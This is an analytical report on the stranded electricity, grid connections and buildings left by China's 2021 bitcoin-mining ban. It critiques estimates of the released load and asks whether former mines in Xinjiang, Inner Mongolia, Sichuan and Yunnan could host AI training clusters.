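# Power left behind by China's 2021 bitcoin-mining ban: its reuse for AI computing and the search for undeclared training clusters

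## Chinese bitcoin mining and the 2021 ban

Bitcoin mining means running specialised computers around the clock to earn newly issued bitcoins. Until 2021 China had more of it than any other country, and nearly 90% of Chinese mining took place in four energy-rich western regions (Xinjiang, Sichuan, Yunnan and Inner Mongolia), according to *The Challenge of Regulating Dirty New Industries* (George, Han and Salvo, 2026). Between February and September 2021 the authorities in those regions, and then in Beijing, shut the industry down. Miners could ship their machines abroad, but the generators, grid connections and buildings stayed behind without a user. "Stranded power" can mean any of these. Who took them over, and whether anyone could now be training AI models at a former mine without having declared it, depends a good deal on what the sites were like.

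### How mining works and why it follows cheap power

Bitcoin has no bank to keep its accounts, so miners keep them. Each miner gathers recent transactions into a block and races the others to solve a mathematical puzzle attached to it, which can only be done by trial and error. Whoever finds a solution first adds the block to a public ledger and collects a reward in new coins. This arrangement is called proof of work. Hashrate is the number of guesses that a miner, or the whole network, makes per second, and one exahash per second (EH/s) is 10^18 guesses per second. Guessing is deliberately expensive. In Dialogue Earth's *‘Great mining migration’*, Anton Dek, who helped create Cambridge University's index of bitcoin's electricity use, explains that the cost keeps an attacker from taking over the network.

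Bitcoin miners went where electricity was cheapest, because it was their main running cost and the number of coins they earned didn't depend on location. The network issued about 900 bitcoins a day worldwide in 2021, according to *The Fall of China's Last Bitcoin Mining Haven* (2021), by the Chinese business outlet Caixin. The network's software resets the difficulty of the puzzle miners solve about every two weeks, so extra machines do not produce extra coins for long. A miner with 1% of the world's hashrate could therefore expect roughly nine coins a day, whether the machines were in Texas or Xinjiang. Miners also had few local customers or suppliers to keep them in one place, so they moved when power became cheaper elsewhere.

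Bitcoin miners use ASICs, chips built for one task, and a bitcoin ASIC cannot train an AI model. (Miners of Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, used general-purpose graphics processors until September 2022.) Anyone converting a former bitcoin mine to AI therefore needs new computers and can reuse at most the power supply and the building.

The amount of power the ban freed is easy to misjudge because people describe a mine's size either by its average load, which is the power it draws over time, or by its capacity, which is the most its connection or generator can supply. Yunnan's energy authority identified 246 small and midsize hydropower stations and told them to stop supplying miners, which it estimated could save about 2 billion kilowatt-hours a year, according to Forkast's *China’s Yunnan province eradicates illegal power supply for Bitcoin mining*. Spread over the 8,760 hours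 in a year, that is an average load of about 228 megawatts (MW), or a little under 1 MW per station. If the miners ran only in the six wettest months, they would have drawn about 457 MW during those months and nothing for the rest of the year, and the connections would have had to carry at least 457 MW. The annual total is the same either way, but the two cases are very different for a tenant who needs power in January.

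### Where the mines stood

The mines of the south-west grew up on electricity that would otherwise have been wasted. Rivers in Sichuan and Yunnan swell in summer, and dams there could generate more than local users or long-distance lines would take, a loss known as curtailment. The Guizhou Energy Bureau's *前三季度重点地区及主要河流（河段）水电利用统计表*, an official table that seems to date from November 2017, lists unused hydropower for the first three quarters of the year as 12.4 terawatt-hours (TWh) in Sichuan and 24.1 TWh in Yunnan. Yunnan's figure is equivalent to an average of about 3.7 gigawatts over the nine months. Sichuan's is probably too low, because according to a footnote it covers only water that stations spilled while adjusting output to follow demand. The same table lists 16.0 TWh of unused hydropower along the Dadu, a river that runs mostly through Sichuan.

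Small generators were well suited to supplying miners. In one Sichuan county, six of the nine small hydropower generators on a local electricity company's network were powering mines, a company executive said in Caixin's *Electric Company in Sichuan Denies Ban on Bitcoin Mining* (2017). The county ran short of power that winter as the rivers fell, and the company sent the generators a notice because some had broken agreements to supply residents before businesses. So at least in the dry season, some of the power that miners used was not surplus.

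Some mines stood beside a dam and drew power directly from it, according to Dialogue Earth. In Yunnan, miners got low rates by making supply deals with individual power stations, according to *China is rationing hydropower* (Barrett, 2021). Such a mine may never have had much connection to the public grid. If so, its closure stranded a generator and a shed, and anyone who wanted year-round power there would have had to build a grid connection.

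Larger mines did business with larger dams, for a while with the province's approval. In July 2019 Sichuan decided to set up demonstration zones for energy-intensive industries to use up summer and autumn hydropower. *Bitcoin dreams dry up in China* reports that nine of the 26 mines the province later ordered to close had been praised as model enterprises for using the surplus. Most of the 26 called themselves technology or big-data companies. Such names were ordinary cover for mines, so a "big data" firm listed next to a dam in a company register is weak evidence of anything else.

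Caixin visited one big site, in Heishui county in Sichuan's Aba (Ngawa) prefecture, about 300 kilometres from the provincial capital. Its owner had negotiated with a state-owned hydropower plant, and workers began putting up the two-floor building in late 2019. At its peak, the site held 80,000 machines and 2,000 giant fans and employed 80 people. It was estimated to earn more than 90 million yuan ($14 million) in the six months when the rivers run high.

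Xinjiang and Inner Mongolia offered miners coal power. Bloomberg's *What helped spur China’s crypto crackdown?* (2021) lists Xinjiang's attractions as cheap coal-fired electricity, low temperatures that kept the machines cool, and weak grids that sometimes left local generators with more power than they could send away. Mines in these regions tended to be inside larger sites. In May 2021, Inner Mongolia's planners listed industrial parks, data centres, cloud-computing firms, factories' own power plants and internet cafés as places they would supervise for mining, according to China Daily's *Sichuan targets virtual currency mining* (2021). An industrial park could lose its miners and carry on with other tenants, so its survival or growth does not show that anyone moved into the miners' hall.

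### The yearly move between coal and water

Miners ran many machines on coal power in Xinjiang during the dry season and trucked them to Sichuan for the rainy season. People in the industry had long described this migration, and Rauchs (2021) measured it in *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus*, using data that his team at the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance had collected. In 2020, Sichuan's share of Chinese mining rose from 14.9% at the start of the wet season to 61.1% at the peak, while Xinjiang's fell from 55.1% to a low of 9.6%. The migration was under way again by 2 May 2021, when a Caixin photographer in Heishui photographed a woman carrying mining-machine components that had come from Xinjiang. Less than three weeks later, the central government spoke out against mining.

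The percentages come from four mining pools, which are services that combine many miners' work and share out the earnings. The Cambridge team located miners by the internet addresses they used to connect to the pools, which together covered about 37% of the network's hashrate. A miner could fake its address through a proxy server, but George and colleagues note that this slows the connection and costs the miner money. They also found that Cambridge's estimate for China before the ban was close to the subsequent drop in the world's total hashrate, a figure that does not depend on addresses. Even so, they used the data only to separate mining hubs from other provinces. It seems safest to read 61.1% as about three-fifths among the miners in these four pools.

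The peak shares of Xinjiang and Sichuan add up to 116% of Chinese mining because the same machines were counted in Xinjiang in one season and in Sichuan in another. The sites together therefore had room and power for more machines than were ever running at once. Adding up the capacity of closed mines overstates the load that miners drew, and some of the Sichuan halls would have been half-empty every winter even without the ban. Only some of the machines moved with the seasons, though. According to George and colleagues, Sichuan and Yunnan together held 63% of China's hashrate in the wet months and 30% in the dry ones, so part of the hydropower fleet stayed in place all year.

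Single-month figures mislead for the same reason. Many articles from 2021 repeat an estimate of about 36% for Xinjiang and 10% for Sichuan from April 2020, before the rainy season. Caixin's *Sichuan to Shutter Crypto Mining in Sweeping Crackdown* (2021) also presents the two figures as shares of Chinese mining, but they are shares of global mining, as Bloomberg reports for Xinjiang and Barrett for Sichuan.

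### From a regional draft to a national ban

China had banned cryptocurrency exchanges and fundraising in 2017, but it left mining to local governments, several of which liked the revenue. Inner Mongolia turned against mining in late February 2021 with draft rules, though accounts of them differ. George and colleagues write that the draft barred new mines and let existing ones continue, whereas Caixin reports a plan to close the whole industry by the end of April, and Carbon Brief's *China Briefing, 27 May 2021* (2021) also describes a plan to end all operations. The stricter account seems right, since Bloomberg reports that the region banned mining in April.

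The central government followed on 21 May. Vice-Premier Liu He chaired a meeting of the State Council's Financial Stability and Development Committee, a top-level body for economic and financial policy, and the participants called for action against bitcoin mining and trading. They set no deadline and mentioned no power cuts, but the provinces imposed both over the next four weeks.

On 25 May Inner Mongolia's planning commission released eight proposed measures against mining for public comment (Caixin, *NDRC Outlines Sweeping Goals to Overhaul Energy Pricing*, 2021). They would have stripped telecoms and internet companies that mined of their licences. The region also planned to discipline officials who helped miners. On 9 June Xinjiang's authorities ordered mining at industrial plants to stop, and Qinghai closed all its mining projects the same day. Yunnan's energy bureau said on 12 June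 that it would cut off miners' power, with a clean-up to finish by the end of the month.

Sichuan acted last, and many miners had expected it to spare them because their electricity there was clean. On 18 June the provincial planning commission and energy bureau told power companies to stop supplying mines immediately and named 26 suspected projects. They also ordered a search of every city and prefecture and barred local officials from approving new mines. (Barrett mistakenly attributes the 18 June order to the national planning agency.) Reports differ on whether the deadline was 20 or 25 June. The earlier date may have applied to the 26 named projects and the later one to the wider search. The Heishui mine shut down at 9 p.m. on 19 June.

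The 26 projects were in Aba, Ganzi, Ya'an, Panzhihua and Liangshan, and most had started up between 2018 and 2021. The list is a good starting point for tracing old sites, but it is surely incomplete. The owner of the Heishui mine had more than ten farms in Sichuan, and industry insiders told Caixin that these used about one-eighth of the electricity consumed by all the province's bitcoin mines. If the other farms were of similar size, Sichuan had about 80, far more than the 26 projects listed, unless some entries covered several farms. Ya'an's city government also promised to root out mining within a year, which suggests that officials there did not think the list named every site.

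National rules came in September, in two notices that people often treat as one. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's central planning agency, issued one with ten other bodies on 3 September and published it on the 24th. It deals directly with mines. Xinhua's *China to tighten clampdown on virtual currency mining* (2021), the official English summary, lists its main terms: no new projects, no electricity from power generators, no public money, and the classification of mining as an industry "to be eliminated". Local governments' success in blocking new mines would count towards their energy-saving assessments. The agencies specifically barred small hydropower firms from supplying mines through the grid or a dedicated line, and banned mining under the name of a data centre, according to China Justice Observer's *China Regulates Virtual Currency "Mining" Activities*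 (2021). They also told officials to distinguish mining from cloud computing and big data, so generators that had supplied miners could still sell to real data centres nearby.

The other notice, dated 15 September, came from the People's Bank of China and nine other bodies. Nearly every clause in the official English text, *Notice on Further Preventing and Resolving the Risks of Virtual Currency Trading*, concerns trading, payments, advertising or crime. Mining comes up once, in a passage on monitoring technology.

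Some mining resumed illegally before the end of 2021. In February 2026, eight agencies issued Notice No. 42, which repealed the central bank's 2021 text but kept the ban. The lawyers 廖 and 夏 (2026) explain in *中国境内虚拟货币监管新规 42 号文的解读与思考* that existing mines must still be found and closed and that new ones remain forbidden.

### Financial risk, energy use and a shortage of power

Officials gave two reasons for these measures, financial risk and energy use, and each body emphasized the one that fell within its own responsibilities. The State Council's *Vice-premier calls on preventing financial risks* (2021), the official account of the 21 May meeting, mentions mining only in a sentence about financial risk and does not mention electricity. Inner Mongolia acted from the start to meet its "dual-control" targets, which limit both a region's total energy consumption and the energy it uses per unit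 of output. In September the NDRC wrote about energy and carbon, and twelve days later the central bank wrote about fraud and money laundering. By November the NDRC was citing both illegal finance and energy waste, according to CGTN's *China to further rectify virtual currency mining activities* (2021).

George and colleagues write that China imposed the ban in May 2021 out of concern for mining's carbon footprint. That explanation fits Inner Mongolia's measures and the September notice fairly well, but not the May statement, which Carbon Brief interpreted at the time as aimed at economic stability rather than emissions.

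Journalists reported further motives besides the official ones. A person who had attended high-level government meetings told Bloomberg that bitcoin miners' use of power had increased demand for coal, and that some producers had reopened idle coal mines without permission, with a rise in deadly accidents. Another source linked bitcoin mining to a Xinjiang coal mine where an accident trapped 21 people in April 2021. Both sources were anonymous and the government did not comment, so this motive is plausible but unconfirmed. It could explain only the closures in coal regions.

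Barrett's more mundane explanation for the hydropower provinces is that their surplus was running out. Drought had cut Yunnan's hydropower supply in April 2021 to 11% below its level two years earlier, while the province's power demand had risen 30% that year. Aluminium producers had moved in for the clean electricity. Yunnan had eight smelters by June, up from three in 2019, and they used 18% of its electricity output. Bitcoin mines employ hardly anyone, so it was easy for officials to favour the smelters when they had to choose.

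I find this convincing for Yunnan but less so for Sichuan, where Barrett's case rests largely on demand for power in Shanghai, even though the transmission line there was not running at full capacity. Feng and Borak, writing the same month, still describe Sichuan as having surplus clean energy. In Yunnan, smelter operators were already waiting for the miners' electricity, and little of it can have gone unused for long. A small dam in Aba that lost its only large customer at the start of the rainy season would have had much more trouble selling its power, unless it had a line to another buyer.

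## Measuring the power released and tracing where it went

Chinese miners were drawing roughly 6 gigawatts (GW) on average in the spring of 2021. Two calculations from unrelated data both come to 6.4 GW, but they differ on individual provinces, so the matching totals are not strong confirmation. The estimate from the bitcoin network is more reliable. Little of the electricity seems to have been wasted after the ban, because coal plants burned less and the mining provinces sent more power to the rest of the country. Some small dams in the south-west may have lost their only customer, but the provincial statistics are too coarse to show it.

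### The estimate from bitcoin's network

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimates the electricity that all bitcoin miners use by combining the network's daily hashrate with an assumed average efficiency for their machines. China Daily's *Green Development in Inner Mongolia* (2021), published on 1 April, gives the latest figure as 121.38 TWh a year. China's share of the hashrate that month was 46%, according to Rauchs. If Chinese machines were about as efficient as machines elsewhere, their average load was

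121.38 TWh × 0.46 ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 6.4 GW.

About nine-tenths of this, or 5.7 GW, would have been in Xinjiang, Sichuan, Yunnan and Inner Mongolia.

Nobody knows exactly which machines miners were running, so the efficiency figure could be some way off. In a footnote, George and colleagues quote a Cambridge estimate with lower and upper bounds, but two of the three numbers seem to be missing a zero. The central figure is printed as 18,300 gigawatt-hours (GWh) a year, about a seventh of what the Netherlands uses, although they write that bitcoin uses more than the Netherlands. If they meant 183 terawatt-hours (TWh), with bounds of 95 and 394, the range runs from about half the central estimate to a little over twice it. Applying the same proportions to 6.4 GW gives a range of 3.3 to 13.8 GW. The true figure is unlikely to be near either end, because the extremes assume that everyone ran either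 the most efficient machines available or the least efficient ones that were still profitable.

Cambridge also refined its best guess in July 2021, three months after the 121 TWh figure appeared in print, and in August 2023 lowered its estimate of the network's 2021 consumption from 104 to 89 TWh. Reducing the estimate of the Chinese load by the same proportion would bring it down to about 5.5 GW.

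On the other hand, the 46% share may be too low. A coal mine in Xinjiang flooded that April, which disrupted bitcoin mining there. Fortune (2021) quotes a tweet in which Elon Musk put the resulting drop in the world's hashrate at 35%, though a tweet is weak evidence for the number. If many machines in Xinjiang were off for part of the month, China's normal share was higher than 46%. April also came before the summer rains, when miners would have been filling the halls in Sichuan.

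The energy research firm Rystad gives a much larger figure. It estimated that China mined about two-thirds of the world's bitcoin in 2020 and used 86 TWh to do so, an average of 9.8 GW (Mellor 2021, *Is China’s Bitcoin crackdown cutting mining’s emissions—or shifting them somewhere else?*). Dividing 86 TWh by two-thirds gives a world total of 129 TWh, not far from Cambridge's 121, so nearly all of the gap between 9.8 and 6.4 GW comes from China's share. That share had been falling for some time, and Rauchs puts it at 75.5% in September 2019. Miners elsewhere were adding new machines, so the fall does not mean that Chinese miners had switched off a third of theirs. Still, 2020 is the wrong year for measuring what the ban released, and 9.8 GW is best treated as a high estimate.

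It is safer to compare these estimates in gigawatts, because their percentages of Chinese electricity demand exaggerate the gap between them. Rystad's 86 TWh was 1.1% of demand, which implies that China used about 7,800 TWh a year. George and colleagues put their estimate at 0.59%, which implies about 9,500 TWh. Measured against Rystad's total, their estimate would be 0.72%.

The Chinese and foreign press published much higher numbers in May 2021. Carbon Brief collected two, a claim that bitcoin mining caused 5% of the carbon emissions from China's power sector and a forecast that Chinese mining would peak at 297 TWh in 2024. The forecast is equivalent to an average of 34 GW and assumes no regulation, so it can't be used to estimate the load that existed when the ban came.

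### The estimate from provincial electricity use

George and colleagues looked for the missing miners in the electricity statistics. They collected monthly consumption for 31 provinces from January 2018 to July 2023 and compared the four mining provinces with the other 27, before and after May 2021. The method is called difference-in-differences. Changes common to all provinces cancel out, and any further change in the mining provinces counts as an effect of the ban. In simplified form, their equation for a province's consumption in a given month is

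consumption = β × (mining province, after the ban) + weather + season + month + trend + error,

where β is the effect they are after. The season term gives each province its own normal level for every month of the year, which takes care of winter heating in the north and summer hydropower in the south-west. The month term absorbs shocks that hit the whole country at once, such as a jump in bitcoin's price. Each province also has its own straight-line trend, and the weather controls cover temperature, rain, humidity and wind.

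The estimated β was −1,170 GWh a month for each mining province, a drop of about 5% from what these provinces had been using. For four provinces, that comes to 4,679 GWh a month, which over an average month of 730 hours is again 6.4 GW.

The margin of error is very wide. The standard error is 669 GWh per province, so a 95% interval for the four provinces together runs from a slight rise in consumption to a fall of 13.6 GW. The result is significant only at the 10% level. A variant called synthetic difference-in-differences, which weights the comparison provinces so that they track the mining provinces before the ban, gives a fall of 5.7 GW, with an interval from just above zero to 11.3 GW. Adding controls for Covid-19 lockdowns, for night-time light as a stand-in for economic activity, and for energy-saving warnings keeps the estimate between 6.2 and 6.8 GW. This stability is somewhat reassuring,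 but it doesn't narrow the interval.

One of the paper's estimates of the fall in Chinese electricity consumption is probably too high. To work out how much mining moved abroad, George and colleagues put Chinese provinces and American states into a single equation. They report that consumption fell by 1,692 GWh a month in each Chinese mining province, which would be 9.3 GW in all. But that figure includes a 419 GWh rise in American mining states, because the equation measures the difference between the changes in the two countries' mining regions. Subtracting the American rise leaves a fall of 1,273 GWh per Chinese province, or 7.0 GW in total. The same correction reduces their figure for fossil-fuel generation from 1,421 to 995 GWh, close to the 953 GWh they found when they studied China alone, so this reading of the equation is very likely right.

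The close match between the main result and the network estimate is also odd. The result is an average over the 27 months to July 2023, and some miners came back during that time. China had 21% of the world's hashrate again by January 2022, according to Forkast. Factories may also have taken over some of the power. Both would shrink the measured fall, so an accurate measurement should have been well below the load miners drew before they left.

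### The provinces do not fit

The ban's effect should be largest where the most mining was, and the single-province results can be checked against other evidence. Inner Mongolia is the best place to do this because officials there published a count. BeInCrypto, citing a Chinese state newspaper, reports that they shut 45 mining projects in the first nine months of 2021 and "theoretically" saved 6.58 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity. If that is an annual saving, as seems likely, it comes to 0.75 GW. CoinDesk's *Inner Mongolia to Shut Down Crypto Mining Industry* (2021) puts the region's share of the world's hashrate at 8%, which would be 1.1 GW. The two figures agree fairly well, given that officials will have missed some mines.

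The table's figures for Sichuan and Xinjiang are the highest and lowest shares of Chinese mining that Rauchs reported for the 2020 wet season, multiplied by a national load of 6.4 GW.

| Province | Change in monthly consumption, GWh (standard error) | As average load | Mining load from other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner Mongolia | −2,867 (154) | −3.9 GW | 0.75 to 1.1 GW |
| Yunnan | −1,738 (214) | −2.4 GW | 0.23 GW at 246 small and midsize hydropower stations; no figure for other sites |
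| Xinjiang | −444 (225) | −0.6 GW | 0.6 to 3.5 GW, depending on the month |
| Sichuan | +354 (231) | +0.5 GW | 1.0 to 3.9 GW, depending on the month |

Inner Mongolia's consumption fell by more than three times the most its miners could have been using. Xinjiang had far more mining than Inner Mongolia but shows only a small fall, about the size of its mining load in the quietest month. Sichuan, the centre of the industry every summer, shows no fall at all. The four errors happen to offset one another, so the total is very close to the network estimate.

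The small standard errors in the table aren't very reliable. Each is for a single province, and this way of calculating errors is known to make them far too small when only one unit received the treatment. The pooled standard error of 669 GWh is more reliable because it reflects how much the four provinces differed.

George and colleagues ran the same kind of comparison on the United States, and their results show that the method easily picks up changes unrelated to the ban. They estimate that the ban raised electricity use in California by 759 GWh a month, with a standard error of 33. That is about 1 GW of new load, but they found no press reports of large mining facilities in the state. Comparing whole countries, they estimate a rise of 8,034 GWh a month in the United States, or 11 GW, which is more than Chinese miners were using before the ban. They call this figure quite large and note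 that it does not account for weather. For the five main American mining states together, they estimate a rise of 2,078 GWh a month, or 2.8 GW, which is at least possible.

For Sichuan, they suggest that mining went underground and that the province enforced the ban leniently at first. Another possibility is that some mines took power straight from dams and never appeared in the provincial figures, so their closure wouldn't appear there either. Ibañez, Ladda and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Unintended Carbon Consequences of Bitcoin Mining Bans* that Cambridge's data on miners' locations also omit off-grid mining. Other customers in Sichuan may also have used more power as the miners used less. The regression measures only the net change, so it can't distinguish a province where the miners stayed from one where other customers took up the power they left.

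### What else cut consumption in 2021

Inner Mongolia closed its bitcoin mines as part of a wider campaign against energy use, and the rest of that campaign could easily account for the excess. The region's draft limits growth in total energy consumption to about 1.9% in 2021 and calls for a 3% cut in energy use per unit of economic output. It also orders energy-intensive plants that started up without proper approval to stop production until they have paid penalties and obtained the missing permits. Caixin's *Bitcoin Mining’s Days Are Numbered in One China Province* (2021) reports that the region would in principle stop approving new coke, steel and ferroalloy projects. The region issued the final notice on 9 March (China Daily, *Inner Mongolia to shut down cryptocurrency mining projects in April*, 2021), two months before the study's "after" period begins.

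A region that had been growing faster than the new limit allowed would fall below its old trend even if it had never had a bitcoin mine, and the equation would count that shortfall as an effect of the mining ban. George and colleagues control for energy-saving pressure, but only in the nine provinces that the central government warned in June 2021, among them Yunnan and Xinjiang. Inner Mongolia, where the problem is greatest, was not one of the nine, so the control does not correct for it there. Night-time light is unlikely to help much either, because a furnace can cut its output without making the region noticeably darker.

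They also dated the ban separately for each province, using February for Inner Mongolia, May for Xinjiang and June for the other two. The estimate rises slightly to 1,245 GWh per province, but the standard error rises to 824, so the result is no longer significant even at the 10% level. Changing the dates also can't separate the effect on Inner Mongolia's miners from the effect on its ferroalloy plants, because the same notice covered both.

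In Yunnan, the obvious alternative explanation is rationing at the aluminium smelters. Barrett, writing about the drought in 2021, put the smelters' share of the province's electricity output at 18%. If Yunnan's output was near the average for the four mining provinces, 32,767 GWh a month, the smelters used about 5,900 GWh a month. A 30% cut in their supply would account for the entire fall that the study attributes to miners. In September 2021 Yunnan also ordered its silicon producers to cut output by about 90% for the rest of the year. The study controls for energy-saving warnings, including Yunnan's, but it assumes that a warning had the same effect in all nine provinces, and few of the others depended on dams and smelters as Yunnan did.

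One rival cause, power rationing in the comparison provinces, would have made the fall in the mining provinces look smaller than it was. Much of China was short of power in September and October 2021, including Guangdong and Jiangsu, two industrial provinces in the comparison group. Covid-19 seems to have mattered less, since George and colleagues found no clear difference in lockdown strictness between mining and other provinces after the ban.

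A reasonable single estimate of the average load in spring 2021 is about 6 GW, with a working range of 5 to 7 GW and Rystad's 9.8 GW as a high case. The network data and the official count in Inner Mongolia support this estimate. The provincial statistics are compatible with it, but also with almost any figure from zero to twice as much. Industry analysts cited by Mellor thought that more than 70% of China's mining capacity went offline in a single week in June.

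### Coal plants burned less and exports rose

When a large customer disappears, a power station can either generate less or sell to someone else. George and colleagues looked for both by running the same comparison on generation and on electricity sent to other provinces. Their figures have all the problems described above, but they are still the best guide to where the power went, and some can be checked against one another.

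Fossil-fuel generation fell by an average of 953 GWh a month, or 5.5%, in each of the four mining provinces, which is about 5.2 GW in total. The monthly fall was 1,796 GWh in Inner Mongolia, 1,014 in Xinjiang and 903 in Yunnan, with no clear change in Sichuan over the year as a whole. Hydropower rose by 1,131 GWh, while wind, solar and total generation changed little.

Coal plants in Yunnan cut back when the miners left, even though over 80% of the province's electricity comes from renewable sources. George and colleagues attribute this to dam operators selling all the power they can generate, with coal plants supplying the rest. A miner beside a dam uses hydropower that would otherwise have gone to a town or factory, which then has to draw on coal. When the miner leaves, the town or factory gets the hydropower back and the coal plant generates less. This works only if a power line with spare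 capacity connects the dam to the town or factory, so the explanation fits large dams on the provincial grid but does not apply well to small dams at the end of a valley.

Power exports to other provinces rose by 1,679 GWh a month per mining province, or 14%. These provinces were already exporting 35% of the power they generated. The increase totals 9.2 GW, well over the load that miners gave up, so some of it must have had other sources. Sichuan and Yunnan account for about four-fifths of the increase, and two dams on their border, Wudongde (10 GW) and Baihetan (16 GW), were coming into service. George and colleagues attribute all of the rise in hydropower and part of the rise in exports to the dams.

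A province that uses less power than before, or generates more, should have that much more to export. Inner Mongolia's figures roughly match this. Consumption fell by 2,867 GWh a month and generation by 1,414 GWh, leaving 1,453 GWh, and exports rose by 1,358 GWh. But since most of the fall in consumption there can't have come from miners, most of the extra exports can't have either. In Xinjiang, exports did not change. Power stations there ran less, and any capacity that miners had been using remained available for new customers.

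Sichuan's electricity figures do not add up. Generation rose by 1,540 GWh a month and consumption by 354 GWh, which leaves about 1,190 GWh for export, but measured exports rose by 3,370 GWh. Yunnan has the opposite problem, with exports about 920 GWh lower than its figures imply. The statistics may record generation at the border dams in one province and its transmission in the other, or they may count electricity that only passes through Sichuan. Combining the two provinces reduces the discrepancy but does not remove it. The rise in Sichuan's exports is therefore not a reliable measure of the power the miners left behind.

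The rise in hydropower is weaker evidence than it looks that the dams still had customers after the mines closed. Output in Sichuan and Yunnan together rose by about 4,160 GWh a month, but Wudongde and Baihetan alone would generate about 7,600 GWh a month once complete, assuming they ran at 40% of capacity, which is modest for dams of this kind. The rise may have been smaller because some turbines were not yet installed or because of drought, but older dams could also have been spilling water. The 246 stations that Yunnan told to stop supplying miners had been providing about 170 GWh a month, so the total would barely have changed even if all of them had shut for good.

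### Small dams in Sichuan

Stranded power is most plausible at small hydropower stations, many of which stopped operating around the time of the ban. Forkast reported in July 2021 that Sichuan's water authority had listed 5,131 small hydropower stations for environmental "rectification". As of 30 June, 243 remained in operation, 3,528 had completed rectification and 1,360 had suspended operations. These figures date from less than two weeks after the province ordered power companies to cut off miners, and they suggest a mass closure of the miners' suppliers.

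The previous year's plan contradicts that reading. In 2020 the same authority counted 5,025 small stations and planned to decommission 1,091 and rectify 3,683, according to a Chinese business newspaper report that Próspero (2021) relays in machine translation in *China Banned Bitcoin Mining. What Happens To Small Hydropower Stations Now?* That left 251 that needed no work. These three groups are close in size to the three in the 2021 figures, so the 243 stations are probably those that never needed work, and the 3,528 that finished their repairs were presumably allowed to run as well. About 3,770 stations would then have been able to operate after the mining ban.

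The authority gave no exact reasons for tightening its scrutiny in 2021, as Forkast notes, but it described the rectification as environmental, and in 2020 its deputy director was already blaming hydropower stations for harming the ecology of Sichuan's rivers. Officials also could not have inspected and repaired more than 3,500 dams in twelve days. The number of suspended stations exceeded the plan by 269. Some of the extra stations may have closed because they lost their miners, but the list had also grown by 106 stations, and nobody has published the reasons for individual cases. Even if all 269 had supplied miners and were the size of the suppliers found in Yunnan, a little under 1 megawatt each, they would have provided about a quarter of a gigawatt.

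Hydropower stations that closed for environmental reasons are also of little use to anyone looking for spare power, because their owners would need permission to restart them, whoever the customer was.

Owners were also putting stations up for sale that summer. One man listed a station in Sichuan for more than 60 million yuan on Xianyu, a second-hand goods website. Sellers told the newspaper that the mining ban was not the reason. One reported needing cash for a property business, and another said he no longer wanted to look after his station. Próspero is sceptical, and a seller does have good reason not to disclose the loss of his best customer. But the stations for sale were mainly in Sichuan, Guangxi, Gansu and Yunnan, and two of those four were not major mining provinces. The report gives no count of listings before and after the ban, so the sales are weak evidence either way.

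The same report includes one station's accounts, which are more informative. In 2011 the station sold all its power to the State Grid, the national grid company. In 2016 the operator built a mining hall nearby and rented it out, and that year the station earned 4.6 million yuan from the grid and 1.8 million from miners. In 2018 the grid paid it 2.7 million and the miners paid 4.1 million. The miners' share of its income rose from 28% to 60% in those two years, while its total income grew by only 6%.

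This station always had a grid connection, so after the ban it lost the miners' business but could still sell to the grid. The size of its loss would depend on whether the grid took everything it could generate in July and August, when every other dam in Sichuan was full too. If the grid refused some of the power, the station had to spill water, as it may have done before the miners arrived. Dams that had never had a grid connection were much worse off, but there is no count of them.

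### What stood idle

The answer differs for generators, grid connections and buildings.

Large generators did not stay idle. Coal plants ran somewhat fewer hours in 2021 and could have supplied a new customer at any time, but so could coal plants across much of China. Within months, the country was rationing electricity because of shortages. Large dams had buyers in other provinces. It is less clear whether the small dams kept running, but most of the known closures among them seem to follow from an environmental plan that predates the ban. Yunnan's order to its 246 stations, which Forkast reported in October 2021, restricted their supply to miners but did not require them to stop generating, so those connected to the grid could continue.

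Several other users wanted the same hydropower. Yunnan's aluminium and silicon producers wanted more of it than they were getting, as the 2021 rationing shows. In 2022, two new transmission lines, each able to carry 8 GW, began taking power from Baihetan to Jiangsu and Zhejiang on the east coast. That August, heat and drought cut Sichuan's hydropower so sharply that the province shut factories in most of its cities. Anyone who had moved into a former mine there for the cheap summer power would have lost it in the middle of summer. Sichuan still had surplus water in wetter months and years, but after 2022 nobody could count on it to have gigawatts to spare.

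Grid connections are harder to trace. A connection consists of a line, transformers and a right to draw a certain amount of power, all of which remain after a tenant leaves. If the official savings are right, Inner Mongolia's 45 closed projects averaged about 17 megawatts each, against less than 1 megawatt for the typical station on Yunnan's list. A 17-megawatt connection is worth taking over, and a neighbour in an industrial park could do so without any public record of a change of use. The deep fall in Inner Mongolia's consumption suggests that no great rush of new users followed in the two years after the ban, as one would expect in a region that had just stopped approving new steel and ferroalloy plants. Some of its connections may therefore have stood unused for a long time. Provincial totals can't show which ones, or whether any are still unused.

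No public statistics cover the miners' buildings, and in many cases miners may not have left much behind. They often worked in modular containers so that they could move quickly, as George and colleagues note. Ibañez and colleagues count the containers and supporting equipment among the things that miners can take with them. Such a site would have kept a concrete base, and perhaps a transformer and an access road. The purpose-built halls in Sichuan, with their thousands of fans, were harder to move.

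## Judging whether a former mine can host AI training

A former bitcoin mine can provide an AI training cluster with a grid connection, industrial land and perhaps the shell of a building, but the new owner has to buy nearly everything else. In China this favours the coal-powered industrial parks of Xinjiang and Inner Mongolia. Most of the remote hydropower sites in Sichuan and Yunnan are unsuitable because their rivers run low for about half the year.

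### The connection and the supply contract

Many of the companies now building AI data centres in the United States began as cryptocurrency miners. Smolaks (2025), in *Crypto mines are turning into AI factories*, writes that their useful assets were land zoned for industry and access to plenty of cheap power. Their mines were otherwise poor data centres because most had no spare power lines or cooling equipment, and no batteries or generators to keep them running if the grid failed.

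Even a former mine's grid connection may need enlarging. Core Scientific, an American mining company, is converting a mine in Denton, Texas, for the AI cloud company CoreWeave. Core Scientific raised the site's access to power from 297 to 394 megawatts (MW) and its leased land from 31 to 78 acres, according to The Energy Mag's *Core Converts Denton Bitcoin Mine to HPC, Secures Expansion Capacity* (2024). The Real Deal (2024) reported that upgrades to the transmission system would follow only between 2027 and 2029.

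Converting a mine to AI computing also changes its supply contract. A mine is a variable load, which can switch off when power is scarce or expensive, while the converted site is a firm load that needs power all the time. KERA News (2024) reported that a Denton council member therefore expected the city to contract directly for solar and wind power to cover the converted site there. A Chinese miner's contract for surplus summer hydropower would be of little use to an AI company in winter, so the company would have to negotiate a new one even if it kept the same grid connection.

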